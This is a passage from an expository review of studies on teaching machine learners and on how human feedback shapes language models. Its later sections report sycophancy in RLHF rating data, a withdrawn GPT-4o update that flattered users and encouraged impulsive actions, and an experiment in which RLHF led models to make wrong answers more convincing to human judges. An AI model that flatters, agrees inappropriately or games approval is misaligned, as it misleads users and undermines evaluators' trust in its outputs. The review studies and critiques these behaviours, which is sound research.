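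The score is 0 if she intended everything the robot learned, and 1 if she intended none of it. Richter and colleagues also set it to 1 if the robot learned nothing.

In one of the paper's examples, a teacher writes "different shapes and colors" and shows a large blue circle, a medium red circle and a medium yellow square. There are three colours but only two shapes, so the robot learns "unique colours" and nothing about shapes. The one concept it learned is one she intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. The paper gives a score of 0.5, which would be correct if the formula divided by the two concepts she intended.

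As printed, the formula leaves out anything the teacher tried and failed to teach. The result would be a perfect match even if she wrongly believed that the robot had learned about shapes, a kind of belief that leads a teacher to move on too soon.

The score also leaves out what the teacher believes about how the robot learns. A teacher who thinks the robot reads her note gets the same score as one who knows it sees only the pieces, provided they write the same words and show the same pieces. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they greatly simplified people's picture of the robot.

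The experiment had three groups of 50 teachers. After each round, a "supervisor", described in the instructions as separate from the robot, gave the first group a response based on the mismatch score. It told the second group only whether the robot had learned anything and told the third group nothing. Every five rounds, all three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle.

The robot learned an average of 10.5 of the 13 concepts in the mismatch group, 9.5 in the group that heard only whether the robot had learned anything, and 8.9 in the group without a supervisor's response. The mismatch group did significantly better than the group without a response (t(98) = 2.78, p = 0.0032). Its advantage over the second group was just significant (t(98) = 1.66, p < 0.05), but only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test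 would give a p-value of about 0.10, so the evidence that the mismatch score helps more than a simple message is weak.

A simple message that the robot has learned something could plausibly seem to confirm a teacher's false idea of how it learns. Suppose she wants the robot to recognise large pieces but shows it three small ones, and it learns "small". The message would encourage her to continue, whereas the mismatch score would be 1.

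The results do not show that the mismatch score corrected such ideas. People in the mismatch group rated the accuracy of their understanding of how the robot learned at 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues infer better understanding from people's next round of teaching. After a positive response, 54% of people in the mismatch group taught the robot a concept in that round, compared with 47% of those told only whether it had learned anything. But in the mismatch group, a positive response meant that the robot had learned what the teacher intended. Such responses therefore went more often to people who already knew how to teach it, and the gap could have appeared even if the responses taught them nothing.

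### A learner that estimates what its teacher thinks it knows

Callaghan and colleagues built a learner that uses a teacher's choice of cards in the card game to infer what she thinks the learner already knows. A teacher's note about her intentions doesn't reveal this.

The learner keeps its own posterior over the rules and an estimate of what the teacher thinks that posterior is. The researchers call this a second-order theory of mind. An ordinary, zeroth-order learner has only the posterior. A first-order learner would also estimate what the teacher believes about the rule, but that would add nothing here because the teacher already knows the rule.

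To estimate the teacher's view, the learner considers several possible teachers, who differ in how strongly a bias or heuristic affects them. After each card, the learner gives more probability to the teachers who would have been likely to play that card. Callaghan and colleagues proposed an earlier version in 2025, in which teachers differed in how rationally they interpreted the learner's replies and in how rational they believed the learner to be. In the 2026 version, the teachers' errors come from the representativeness heuristic and confirmation bias.

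A teacher who uses the representativeness heuristic relies too much on resemblance when she judges what the learner will infer from a card. The model measures resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. For simplicity, suppose the list for the rule contains only "red", and the list for each card contains its colour, fill, number and shape. Every red card then has a similarity of 0.5 to the rule, and every green card 0. A parameter β sets how much this similarity affects the teacher's judgement. If the effect is strong, she keeps playing red and blue cards and neglects cards that would eliminate rules about shape, number or fill.

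The model uses the same function for confirmation bias, but applies it to how the teacher interprets the learner's replies. A teacher with this bias expects the replies to be about her own rule, such as whether red belongs in Bin 1. She doesn't expect a reply about diamonds, although the learner may still need to find out whether diamonds matter.

The learner can make two kinds of statement. By default, it makes a confidence statement, such as "I think the Class is Shape," about the part of the rule it would gain most from resolving. If it estimates that the teacher is sufficiently wrong about what the learner knows, it adds an understanding statement, which might begin "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and then names another class that is still possible.

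In simulations, the learner gave the correct model of the teacher a final probability of 0.99 when the teacher was biased and 0.90 when she was not. This shows that the method can work when the learner's candidate models include the correct one, which nobody can guarantee with human teachers. The biased teacher also took longer to teach the rule, with sessions still going at the 31st card, whereas the unbiased teacher had finished before the 23rd.

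### Thirty people teach three learners

Callaghan and colleagues then recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30 of them. They excluded three who had not understood the task and two whose software had failed. Each person taught three learners, and the researchers varied the order between people:

- The second-order learner added an understanding statement to its confidence statement when it detected a misunderstanding. Otherwise it made one confidence statement.
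- The matched learner made two confidence statements whenever the second-order model detected a misunderstanding, and one at other times.
- The random learner made two confidence statements at random times, and one otherwise.

The extra confidence statements kept the second-order learner from having an advantage simply because it said more.

The main measure was relative information gain, the information the learner gained from a card divided by what it would have gained from the best available card. For example, suppose the teacher whose red card in Bin 1 left 16 rules has a learner that only crosses out impossible rules. Her best second card is a green one that differs from the first in every class, placed in Bin 1. It leaves 8 rules, a gain of one bit. The blue near-copy of her first card leaves 9, so its relative information gain is log₂(16/9), or 0.83. The blue card that differs in every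 class leaves 12, for a relative information gain of 0.42.

The researchers compared the cards people played after one-statement replies, and separately after two-statement replies. The three learners differed significantly in both cases (F(2,58) = 7.163, p < 0.002 after one statement; F(2,58) = 7.888, p < 0.0009 after two). The differences between pairs of learners were as follows:

| Comparison | After one statement | After two statements |
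|---|---|---|
| Second-order better than matched | No difference reported | t(29) = 3.315, p < 0.0025 |
| Second-order better than random | t(29) = 3.851, p < 0.0006 | t(29) = 3.199, p < 0.003 |
| Matched better than random | t(29) = 2.358, p < 0.025 | No difference reported |

More informative cards should make teaching faster, but the evidence for this was weaker. People played fewer cards before successfully ending a session with the second-order learner than with the matched learner (t(29) = 2.108, p < 0.044), though the overall difference between the three learners was not significant (F(2,58) = 2.614, p < 0.082). They also made somewhat fewer premature attempts to end the session with the second-order learner, but neither the overall difference (F(2,58) = 2.394, p < 0.100) nor the comparison with the matched learner (t(29) = 1.919, p < 0.065) was significant. Thinking time per card,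 session length and the number of unnecessary cards played after the learner knew the rule did not differ significantly.

People rated the second-order learner's replies as more useful, at 3.62 versus 3.14 for each of the other learners. The researchers had also predicted that people would feel more confident with the second-order learner, but found no evidence of this. When people tried to end a session, their average confidence that the learner knew the rule was 3.23 with the second-order learner, 3.18 with the matched learner and 3.02 with the random one, but the differences were not significant. Many people wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach, or that they couldn't tell them apart.

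Teachers' calibration can change even when their confidence doesn't. If they made fewer premature attempts to end a session while remaining equally confident, their confidence would have become better justified. The study collected a confidence rating at every attempt, and the program could determine whether the attempt was premature. The researchers could have used these data to roughly estimate teachers' overconfidence, but they reported only the average ratings.

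### What could explain the more informative cards

The comparison between the second-order and matched learners after two statements is the most convincing result. Both learners made the same number of statements and used the same model to decide when to make them, so the difference is probably due to what they said. The result would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

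The comparison with the random learner depended on a decision the researchers made during the analysis. The second-order model needs several cards to detect a misunderstanding, so its two-statement replies come later in a session, when fewer informative cards are left. The random learner could make two statements from the start, so the researchers counted its replies only from step 3, the average step (rounded up) at which the other two learners first made two statements. The adjustment was reasonable, but they did not report whether other starting points would have given the same result.

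The same imbalance could have favoured the second-order and matched learners after one-statement replies. Since their two-statement replies came later, more of their one-statement replies came early, when informative cards were plentiful. Their one-statement replies also came when the model had detected no misunderstanding, which may have been when people were already teaching well. The random learner's one-statement replies were spread over the whole session. The researchers concluded that well-timed replies improve teaching, but this comparison may partly reflect when the replies occurred and how well people were already teaching.

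Even the most convincing result does not establish that the learner corrected a confirmation bias. Callaghan and colleagues did not make some teachers more biased than others, or measure bias separately from the game. The learner inferred bias from the cards people played, using a model that assumes biases are the source of their mistaken beliefs. The 2025 proposal itself mentions that the source could also be a teacher's assumption that the learner has to see every red card before it can understand the rule for red. Such a teacher would play many red cards even if she weighed the learner's replies without bias. An understanding statement would help her too, because she would learn from it which alternatives the learner has not yet eliminated.

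The study also cannot separate confirmation bias from the representativeness heuristic. Both have the same mathematical form in the model, and both can lead a teacher to concentrate on the colours in her rule. If a teacher chooses a more informative card after an understanding statement, either bias may have weakened, or she may have learned something new about the learner. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change what teachers expect while keeping the learner and its replies the same.

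The researchers measured how informative people's cards were, but they did not test the learner's calibration, meaning whether it was right as often as "I know" or "I think" implied. They also did not check the learner's estimates of what people thought it knew. They could have started by comparing those estimates with people's ratings, given after every reply, of how confident they were that it was learning.

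## Experiments in which teachers see the machine's guesses

In the card game, the teacher saw the learner's beliefs so that she could choose better cards, but her rule still decided where each card went. With other learners, the teacher answers a question and sees the learner's own guess at the answer. Her answer may then partly repeat that guess. If the learner treats her answer as independent evidence, it counts the data behind its guess twice.

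### How a repeated guess turns into evidence

Suppose a learner predicts star ratings from customer reviews, and its data give an 80% probability that the word "sturdy" helps to predict them. The teacher sees this estimate and has to enter her own. She has no opinion, so she enters 80%. The learner started at odds of 4 to 1 and treats her answer as new evidence worth another 4 to 1, which brings the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she then sees 94% and enters that too, the odds rise to 256 to 1, or 99.6%, even though neither of her answers added any information.

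Even disagreement can have this effect. If the learner is 80% confident, or 4 to 1, and the teacher thinks that is too high and returns 60%, or 1.5 to 1, the learner multiplies the odds to get 6 to 1 and becomes 86% confident.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, proposed a correction. The learner divides the odds the teacher returns by the odds it displayed:

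evidence from the teacher = odds returned / odds displayed

If the teacher leaves the estimate at 80%, the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the learner stays at 80%. If she answers 60%, the ratio is 1.5/4 = 0.375, which moves the learner from 80% to 60%. In this one-word example, the corrected learner always ends up at the teacher's answer, because the method assumes she has already combined the displayed estimate with her own knowledge by Bayes' rule.

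She may not have done so. Suppose her own knowledge supports "sturdy" at 3 to 1. If she combines it with the displayed 4 to 1, she returns 12 to 1, or 92%, and dividing by the displayed odds recovers her 3 to 1. If she ignores the display, she returns 3 to 1, or 75%. The division then gives 0.75, so the learner treats her support as mild disagreement and drops to 75% when it should have risen to 92%. The learner becomes underconfident if it corrects for a display she ignored, and overconfident if it fails to correct for one she used.

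### A test with product reviews

Daee and colleagues tested the correction with 48 students and researchers, and analysed data from 45 after excluding three who had left most questions unanswered or finished in under three minutes. The learner had trained on 500 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and had to predict the star ratings, from one to five, of 4,649 others. People used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words and phrases was relevant to the rating. The sliders all started at zero in one version and at the learner's estimates in the other. People knew where the starting positions came from.

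| | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 23 | 22 |
| Average correlation between people's answers and the learner's estimates | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Test error before feedback | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Test error after feedback | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Test error after feedback and correction | – | 1.705 |

The test error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Feedback from people who saw the estimates reduced it by 0.091, and the correction reduced it by a further 0.039 (p = 7 × 10⁻⁷). The correction improved predictions for all 22 people.

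Some of the averages show how double counting can preserve a learner's mistakes. The learner gave "recommend" a 16% probability of being relevant, and people who saw that estimate answered 74% on average. If we consider only this word, a learner that counted both figures as independent evidence would move to 35%, even though people had seen its estimate and overruled it. The corrected learner would move to 74%. For "best", the learner showed 89% and people answered 90%, so the uncorrected learner would move to 99%.

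The correlations are weaker evidence that people copied. The answers of people who never saw the estimates still correlated with them (0.33), presumably because anyone can tell that words like "great" and "disappointed" are related to a rating. Only the extra 0.13 among people who saw the estimates suggests that the display influenced them. The comparison is also imperfect because a slider that starts at zero can itself cause anchoring, in which a value already shown pulls a later judgement towards it. People whose sliders started at zero gave "great" an average of 0.83, while those who saw an estimate of 1.00 gave it 0.95.

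After the correction, the correlation with the learner's estimates fell to −0.017. Daee and colleagues take this as a sign that the method worked. But people would agree with the learner to some extent even without seeing its estimates, so the correction probably removed some genuine agreement too. Ten of the 22 people said they had not considered the estimates much, yet the correction improved predictions for them as well, though by less on average. They may have underestimated how much the display affected them. The correction may also help for another reason, such as giving more weight to answers that contradict the learner.

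The study measured prediction error but not calibration, so it doesn't show whether double counting made the learner overconfident or whether the correction brought its confidence into line with its accuracy. It also had only one round of feedback, so the error had no chance to compound. The program recorded an answer only if the person moved the slider, so someone who agreed exactly with the estimate and left the slider alone added no data. As a result, the learner rarely received the simplest kind of repetition, its own estimate returned unchanged.

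### Suggested labels

Many teachers give labels rather than probabilities, and a label the teacher copied looks the same as one she worked out. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students classify tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, opposed, neutral or unrelated. One group of seven worked without help. Another saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. A third saw the same model's suggestions at first, but in the second round the researchers retrained a separate copy for each student on that student's own labels. They removed one student in this group, who had accepted almost every suggestion within a second.

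The researchers checked accuracy on 60 of the expert-labelled tweets. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between students. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Group | Suggestions that were correct | Students' accuracy | Agreement between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 97% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Retrained model | 94% | 83% | 0.65 |

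The suggestions clearly helped on these tweets, but they were unusually accurate because the model had trained on the same expert data. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. Students who accepted every suggestion on the 60 tweets would have done better than either group did.

As a rough calculation, if students copied the suggestion on some share of the tweets and judged the rest themselves with 71% accuracy, they would have to copy 77% of the suggestions to reach 91% accuracy overall when the suggestions were 97% correct. If they copied as often from suggestions that were 68% correct, their accuracy would be 69%, slightly worse than with no help. Their agreement with each other could still rise, because they would be copying the same suggestions. High agreement between people who saw the same guess is therefore weaker evidence that they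 are right than the same agreement between people who worked independently.

Beck and colleagues concluded that the students were still able to question the model's suggestions. The students accepted about 72% of the fixed model's suggestions and 69% of the retrained models', and these rates hardly changed between rounds. They also corrected one of the model's typical mistakes, changing its "neutral" label to "unrelated" 99 times in the fixed-model group.

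Retraining could have created the loop in the "sturdy" example, because each model learned from labels that its own suggestions may have influenced. Beck and colleagues found no general increase in acceptance, but students differed widely. The student who accepted the most suggestions in the second round had a model that changed relatively little, while another student accepted fewer as the model adapted. Only six students remained in the group, too few to establish how common either pattern is.

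Suggestions have a stronger effect when several answers are defensible. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as why people had or hadn't been vaccinated. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions appeared as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

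People accepted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels, but they didn't work faster. In the main experiment, they spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. With suggestions, people reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their failure rate on simple comprehension questions did not change significantly. We can't tell from the study whether they were overconfident, because the excerpts had no independent correct labels.

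Schroeder and colleagues assigned a label to an excerpt if at least three of its five annotators chose it. A majority vote like this can magnify a suggestion's moderate influence on each annotator. For example, if a suggestion raises each annotator's chance of choosing a borderline label from 40% to 60%, the chance that a majority chooses it rises from 32% to 68%.

When the researchers evaluated language models against the assisted labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly. This is double counting in testing rather than in training, because the model's guesses influence the labels, and its agreement with those labels then appears to confirm the guesses.

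### Explanations and confidence scores

A guess may be more persuasive when it comes with an explanation. In *Explainable Active Learning* (2020), Ghai, Liao and colleagues had 36 people teach a program to predict whether a customer earned more than $80,000 a year. The program used active learning, meaning it chose which cases to ask about. It chose those where its predictions were least certain, and retrained after every answer. Twelve people saw only the customer's details, twelve also saw the program's guess, and twelve saw the guess with a chart of the features behind it.

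When the program had only just started learning, people's answers matched its guesses 55% of the time if they couldn't see the guesses, 58% if they could, and 63% if they also saw the chart. The chart's effect depended on how well people knew the task, as measured in practice trials. Compared with seeing the guess alone, also seeing the chart made knowledgeable people more accurate at labeling and less knowledgeable people less accurate (p = 0.03 for the difference in effect). It also made less knowledgeable people more likely to accept wrong guesses (p = 0.05).

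The charts drew some people towards the program's mistakes. This didn't significantly reduce how much the program learned, although groups of twelve are too small to rule out moderate harm. The charts also helped people judge the program. Those who saw them trusted the new program less, and put more trust in a version that had already learned from 200 correct answers.

A confidence score can also lead a teacher to stop too early. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) watched 14 children aged 7 to 13 train an image classifier with a webcam and origami shapes. The screen showed the classifier's confidence in each of three classes. Three of the children kept training until the displayed confidence reached 100%.

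That figure described the picture in front of the camera, and the scores for the three classes added up to 100% whatever the picture contained. It did not measure how well the classifier would do with another person or background. Amber had trained her classifier with her head in view. When she demonstrated it to the group, the camera caught only part of her head, and the confidence fell. John found that his classifier was unreliable with his partner's face, so he covered the camera with coloured stickers. This made the task easier, but his classifier now recognised colours instead of origami.

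The children did not believe every high score. They regarded 100% for the wrong class as a mistake, and when they swapped classifiers, they deliberately tried unfamiliar faces, hands and shapes. These tests often revealed problems that the classifiers' creators had missed in their own tests. Dwivedi and colleagues recommend showing children the scores because the scores encouraged such experiments. The study was qualitative and did not measure calibration, so it shows how a display can become a stopping rule but not how often that leads to overconfidence.

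### Teachers who become more critical

Seeing a learner's guesses does not always make people overestimate it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. One group corrected the system's mistakes and expected it to learn from the corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong, with no suggestion that the system would use their answers.

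The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 photographs, and there was no learner. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who gave corrections rated the system as less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). Both effects were fairly small, and neither depended significantly on whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

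Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort and makes it more memorable. The lower estimates from people who corrected the system count against the idea that teachers generally become too optimistic about a machine they have taught. They don't show that correcting the system made people better calibrated, since a lower estimate is an improvement only for someone whose estimate would otherwise have been too high. Anchoring is also still possible, because a person can distrust a system and still place a box closer to its guess than she would have alone.

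Among the people in the experiment who gave corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was using their feedback correctly than those who saw it stay the same (p < 0.05), although the system used none of their feedback. Teachers who wrongly credit themselves with an improvement may repeat a method that taught the learner nothing.

First impressions could also affect how much a teacher relies on the guesses. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with a similar but harder task. People had six seconds to confirm or move a box that a fictitious classifier had placed on a blurred photograph of a face. In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but its mistakes came mainly early for one group, came mainly late for another,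 and were spread evenly for the third.

The order in which people saw the classifier's mistakes made little difference. On average, people's boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups, and their ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7. The only clear effect was on how much more people's final boxes overlapped with the classifier's wrong boxes on difficult images than on easy ones. The difference was 5 percentage points for people who had seen most of the mistakes early, and 9 or 11 points in the other groups. Early mistakes seem to have made people slightly less willing to rely on the classifier when they were unsure.

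In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were told that the classifier had been updated in between. In the first session, the classifier's accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. In that session, people's boxes overlapped with the classifier's by 61% to 63% in every group, and what they had seen earlier had no significant effect on the overlap. Accuracy averaged 78% in all three groups, though the researchers found a small order effect when they separated right boxes from wrong ones. They concluded that order effects "do not appear to pose a significant issue" for this kind of teaching.

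That conclusion covers only the order of the guesses. The experiments could not test whether people should see them at all, because everyone saw a box and there was no unaided group for comparison. There are some signs that the boxes influenced people's answers. In the first experiment, people covered 80% of the face when the classifier's box was right and 69% when it was wrong, although different images and the time needed to move a box could explain part of the gap. Half of the wrong boxes overlapped with a quarter of the face and the other half missed it, so perfect corrections would still have overlapped with the wrong boxes by 12.5% on average. The actual overlap was 14% on easy images and 22% on difficult ones. People almost completely corrected the mistakes they could see, and may have relied on the classifier when they could not find the face.

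### When to show the guess

Seeing the learner's guesses is most useful when the teacher uses them to judge the learner. She can use them to choose what to teach next, as a program did when it adjusted its rent examples to each student's latest guess. They can also help her decide when to stop, provided she tests the learner on cases unlike the ones she taught.

The same display contaminates her feedback when it shows the machine's answer to the question she is about to answer and the learner treats her reply as independent. A good guess may still be worth showing if the aim is to get accurate labels from people who know less than the model, as with the 60 tweets. But copied labels give the model that suggested them no new information and cannot be used to test it independently.

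Active learning makes this worse because it has the teacher label the cases where the program's guess is least certain, with a probability close to 50%. If the screen shows only "less than $80,000", the teacher can't tell that the program gives this answer a probability of, say, 52%. If she accepts it because she has no better idea, the program records an ordinary label and trains on it as if she had known the answer.

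The simplest way to keep both benefits is to record the teacher's answer before showing her the machine's guess. If she has to see the guess first, dividing her odds by the displayed odds can remove the repetition, but only if she answers with a probability and only to the extent that she used the display.

A teacher who never copies the learner's guesses can still mislead it if it doesn't account for how those guesses affected her choice of examples. Suppose she sees that the card learner is uncertain whether green cards belong in Bin 1, so she correctly places five green cards to teach it the answer. If the learner also estimates how common green cards are, and treats her choices as random draws from the deck, it will overestimate how common they are.

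## Evidence from language models trained on human ratings

Chatbots are the largest deployed case of teaching by feedback. Their teachers are raters, who pick the better of two answers, and users, who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Unlike the teacher in the card game, a rater does not see the learner update, because training happens later and combines her ratings with other people's.

### How a preference becomes a habit

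Developers first train a base model to predict text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people compare answers, and the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). All training after pretraining is called post-training.

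Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant without a separate reward model, the ideal result of training is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

Here β sets how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model used to agree half the time, its odds of agreeing become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it now agrees 98% of the time. Counting every rating ten times would have the same effect. A mild preference for a confident tone would grow similarly. Real training rarely reaches this ideal and also rewards many other qualities, so the 98% is only an illustration of how amplification can work.

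### Ratings that favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in real ratings. They used "sycophancy" to mean seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a model to predict raters' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, which made it about as accurate as a large reward model.

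Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. Training can amplify an effect of this size. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, a 56% preference for one answer over another would lead the model to favor it 92% of the time.

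Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with explanations above the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it favoured the persuasive reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, their errors show the difficulty of recognising a persuasive falsehood, not a tendency to favour their own beliefs.

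Optimizing for the scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be the only cause of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the ratings with a stricter definition. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. The gap in this table is how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

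| Ratings | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (the dataset Sharma and colleagues sampled) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Leaving out ties, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable, because agreeing with a correct claim is usually right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. These raters were real users judging replies to their own questions, so their own views were often at stake, which is a condition for confirmation bias. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who imagined having written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries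 to capture diverse values. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the raters' role may not explain the whole difference.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions. Across 14 existing models, placing a profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. This involved no new training, although earlier training may have made the models susceptible.

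### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), partly blames a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

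This resembles the tidy teacher's case, in which the learner was wrong about how the feedback arose. A reward based on thumbs-up clicks counts each click as evidence of a good answer. If some users click because the answer agreed with them, training will reward agreement even when the clicks are counted accurately.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to a small trial in which users seemed to like the new model. That trial was a poor check because it measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to get. The people who tested their object recognisers on photos resembling the training photos had a similar problem.

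Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with goals clearly different from those it wanted, since its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that user approval can differ from what developers intend. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, because their views are not usually the subject of the conversation.

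### Approval without correctness

Training could also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

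| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained, judges were also more often 100% confident in wrong answers about the stories. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence ratings as probabilities, because the payments discouraged judges from answering 50%. The ratings therefore can't be used to measure the judges' overconfidence.

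Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the study's training set-up had serious flaws. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true.

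Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still did not rise as accuracy fell. Missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain why its reward originally rose as its accuracy fell.

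The replication covered only one of the three training set-ups and none of the human judging. People in the original study did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, including in the programming task, where the code truncated only about a third of the problems. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, in which developers would normally make sure the model was given the text it was answering questions about.

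### Calibration before and after post-training

The evidence discussed so far concerns what models say and whether people believe it. Researchers measure a model's own confidence separately, either by looking at the probability it gives each possible answer or by asking it to state its confidence in words.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, meaning how closely the probabilities the model gave its answers matched how often those answers were correct. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was worse after post-training. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, so a model can become more truthful while its probabilities become less reliable.

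The explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with the pretraining penalty, −ln of the probability the model gave to the text that actually appeared. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. If the model were too confident overall, lowering its probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the error.

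Optimising a model to give correct answers can make it overconfident even when no human raters are involved. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40% of being correct. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of giving the likelier answer towards 100%. If we treat that probability as the model's confidence, the model is overconfident by 0.4 when it reaches 100%.

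Some later comparisons fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three related versions of a model and finds that the one trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes further fine-tuning as a remedy. But DPO adds preference data as well as a new training objective, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of a bias in the ratings.

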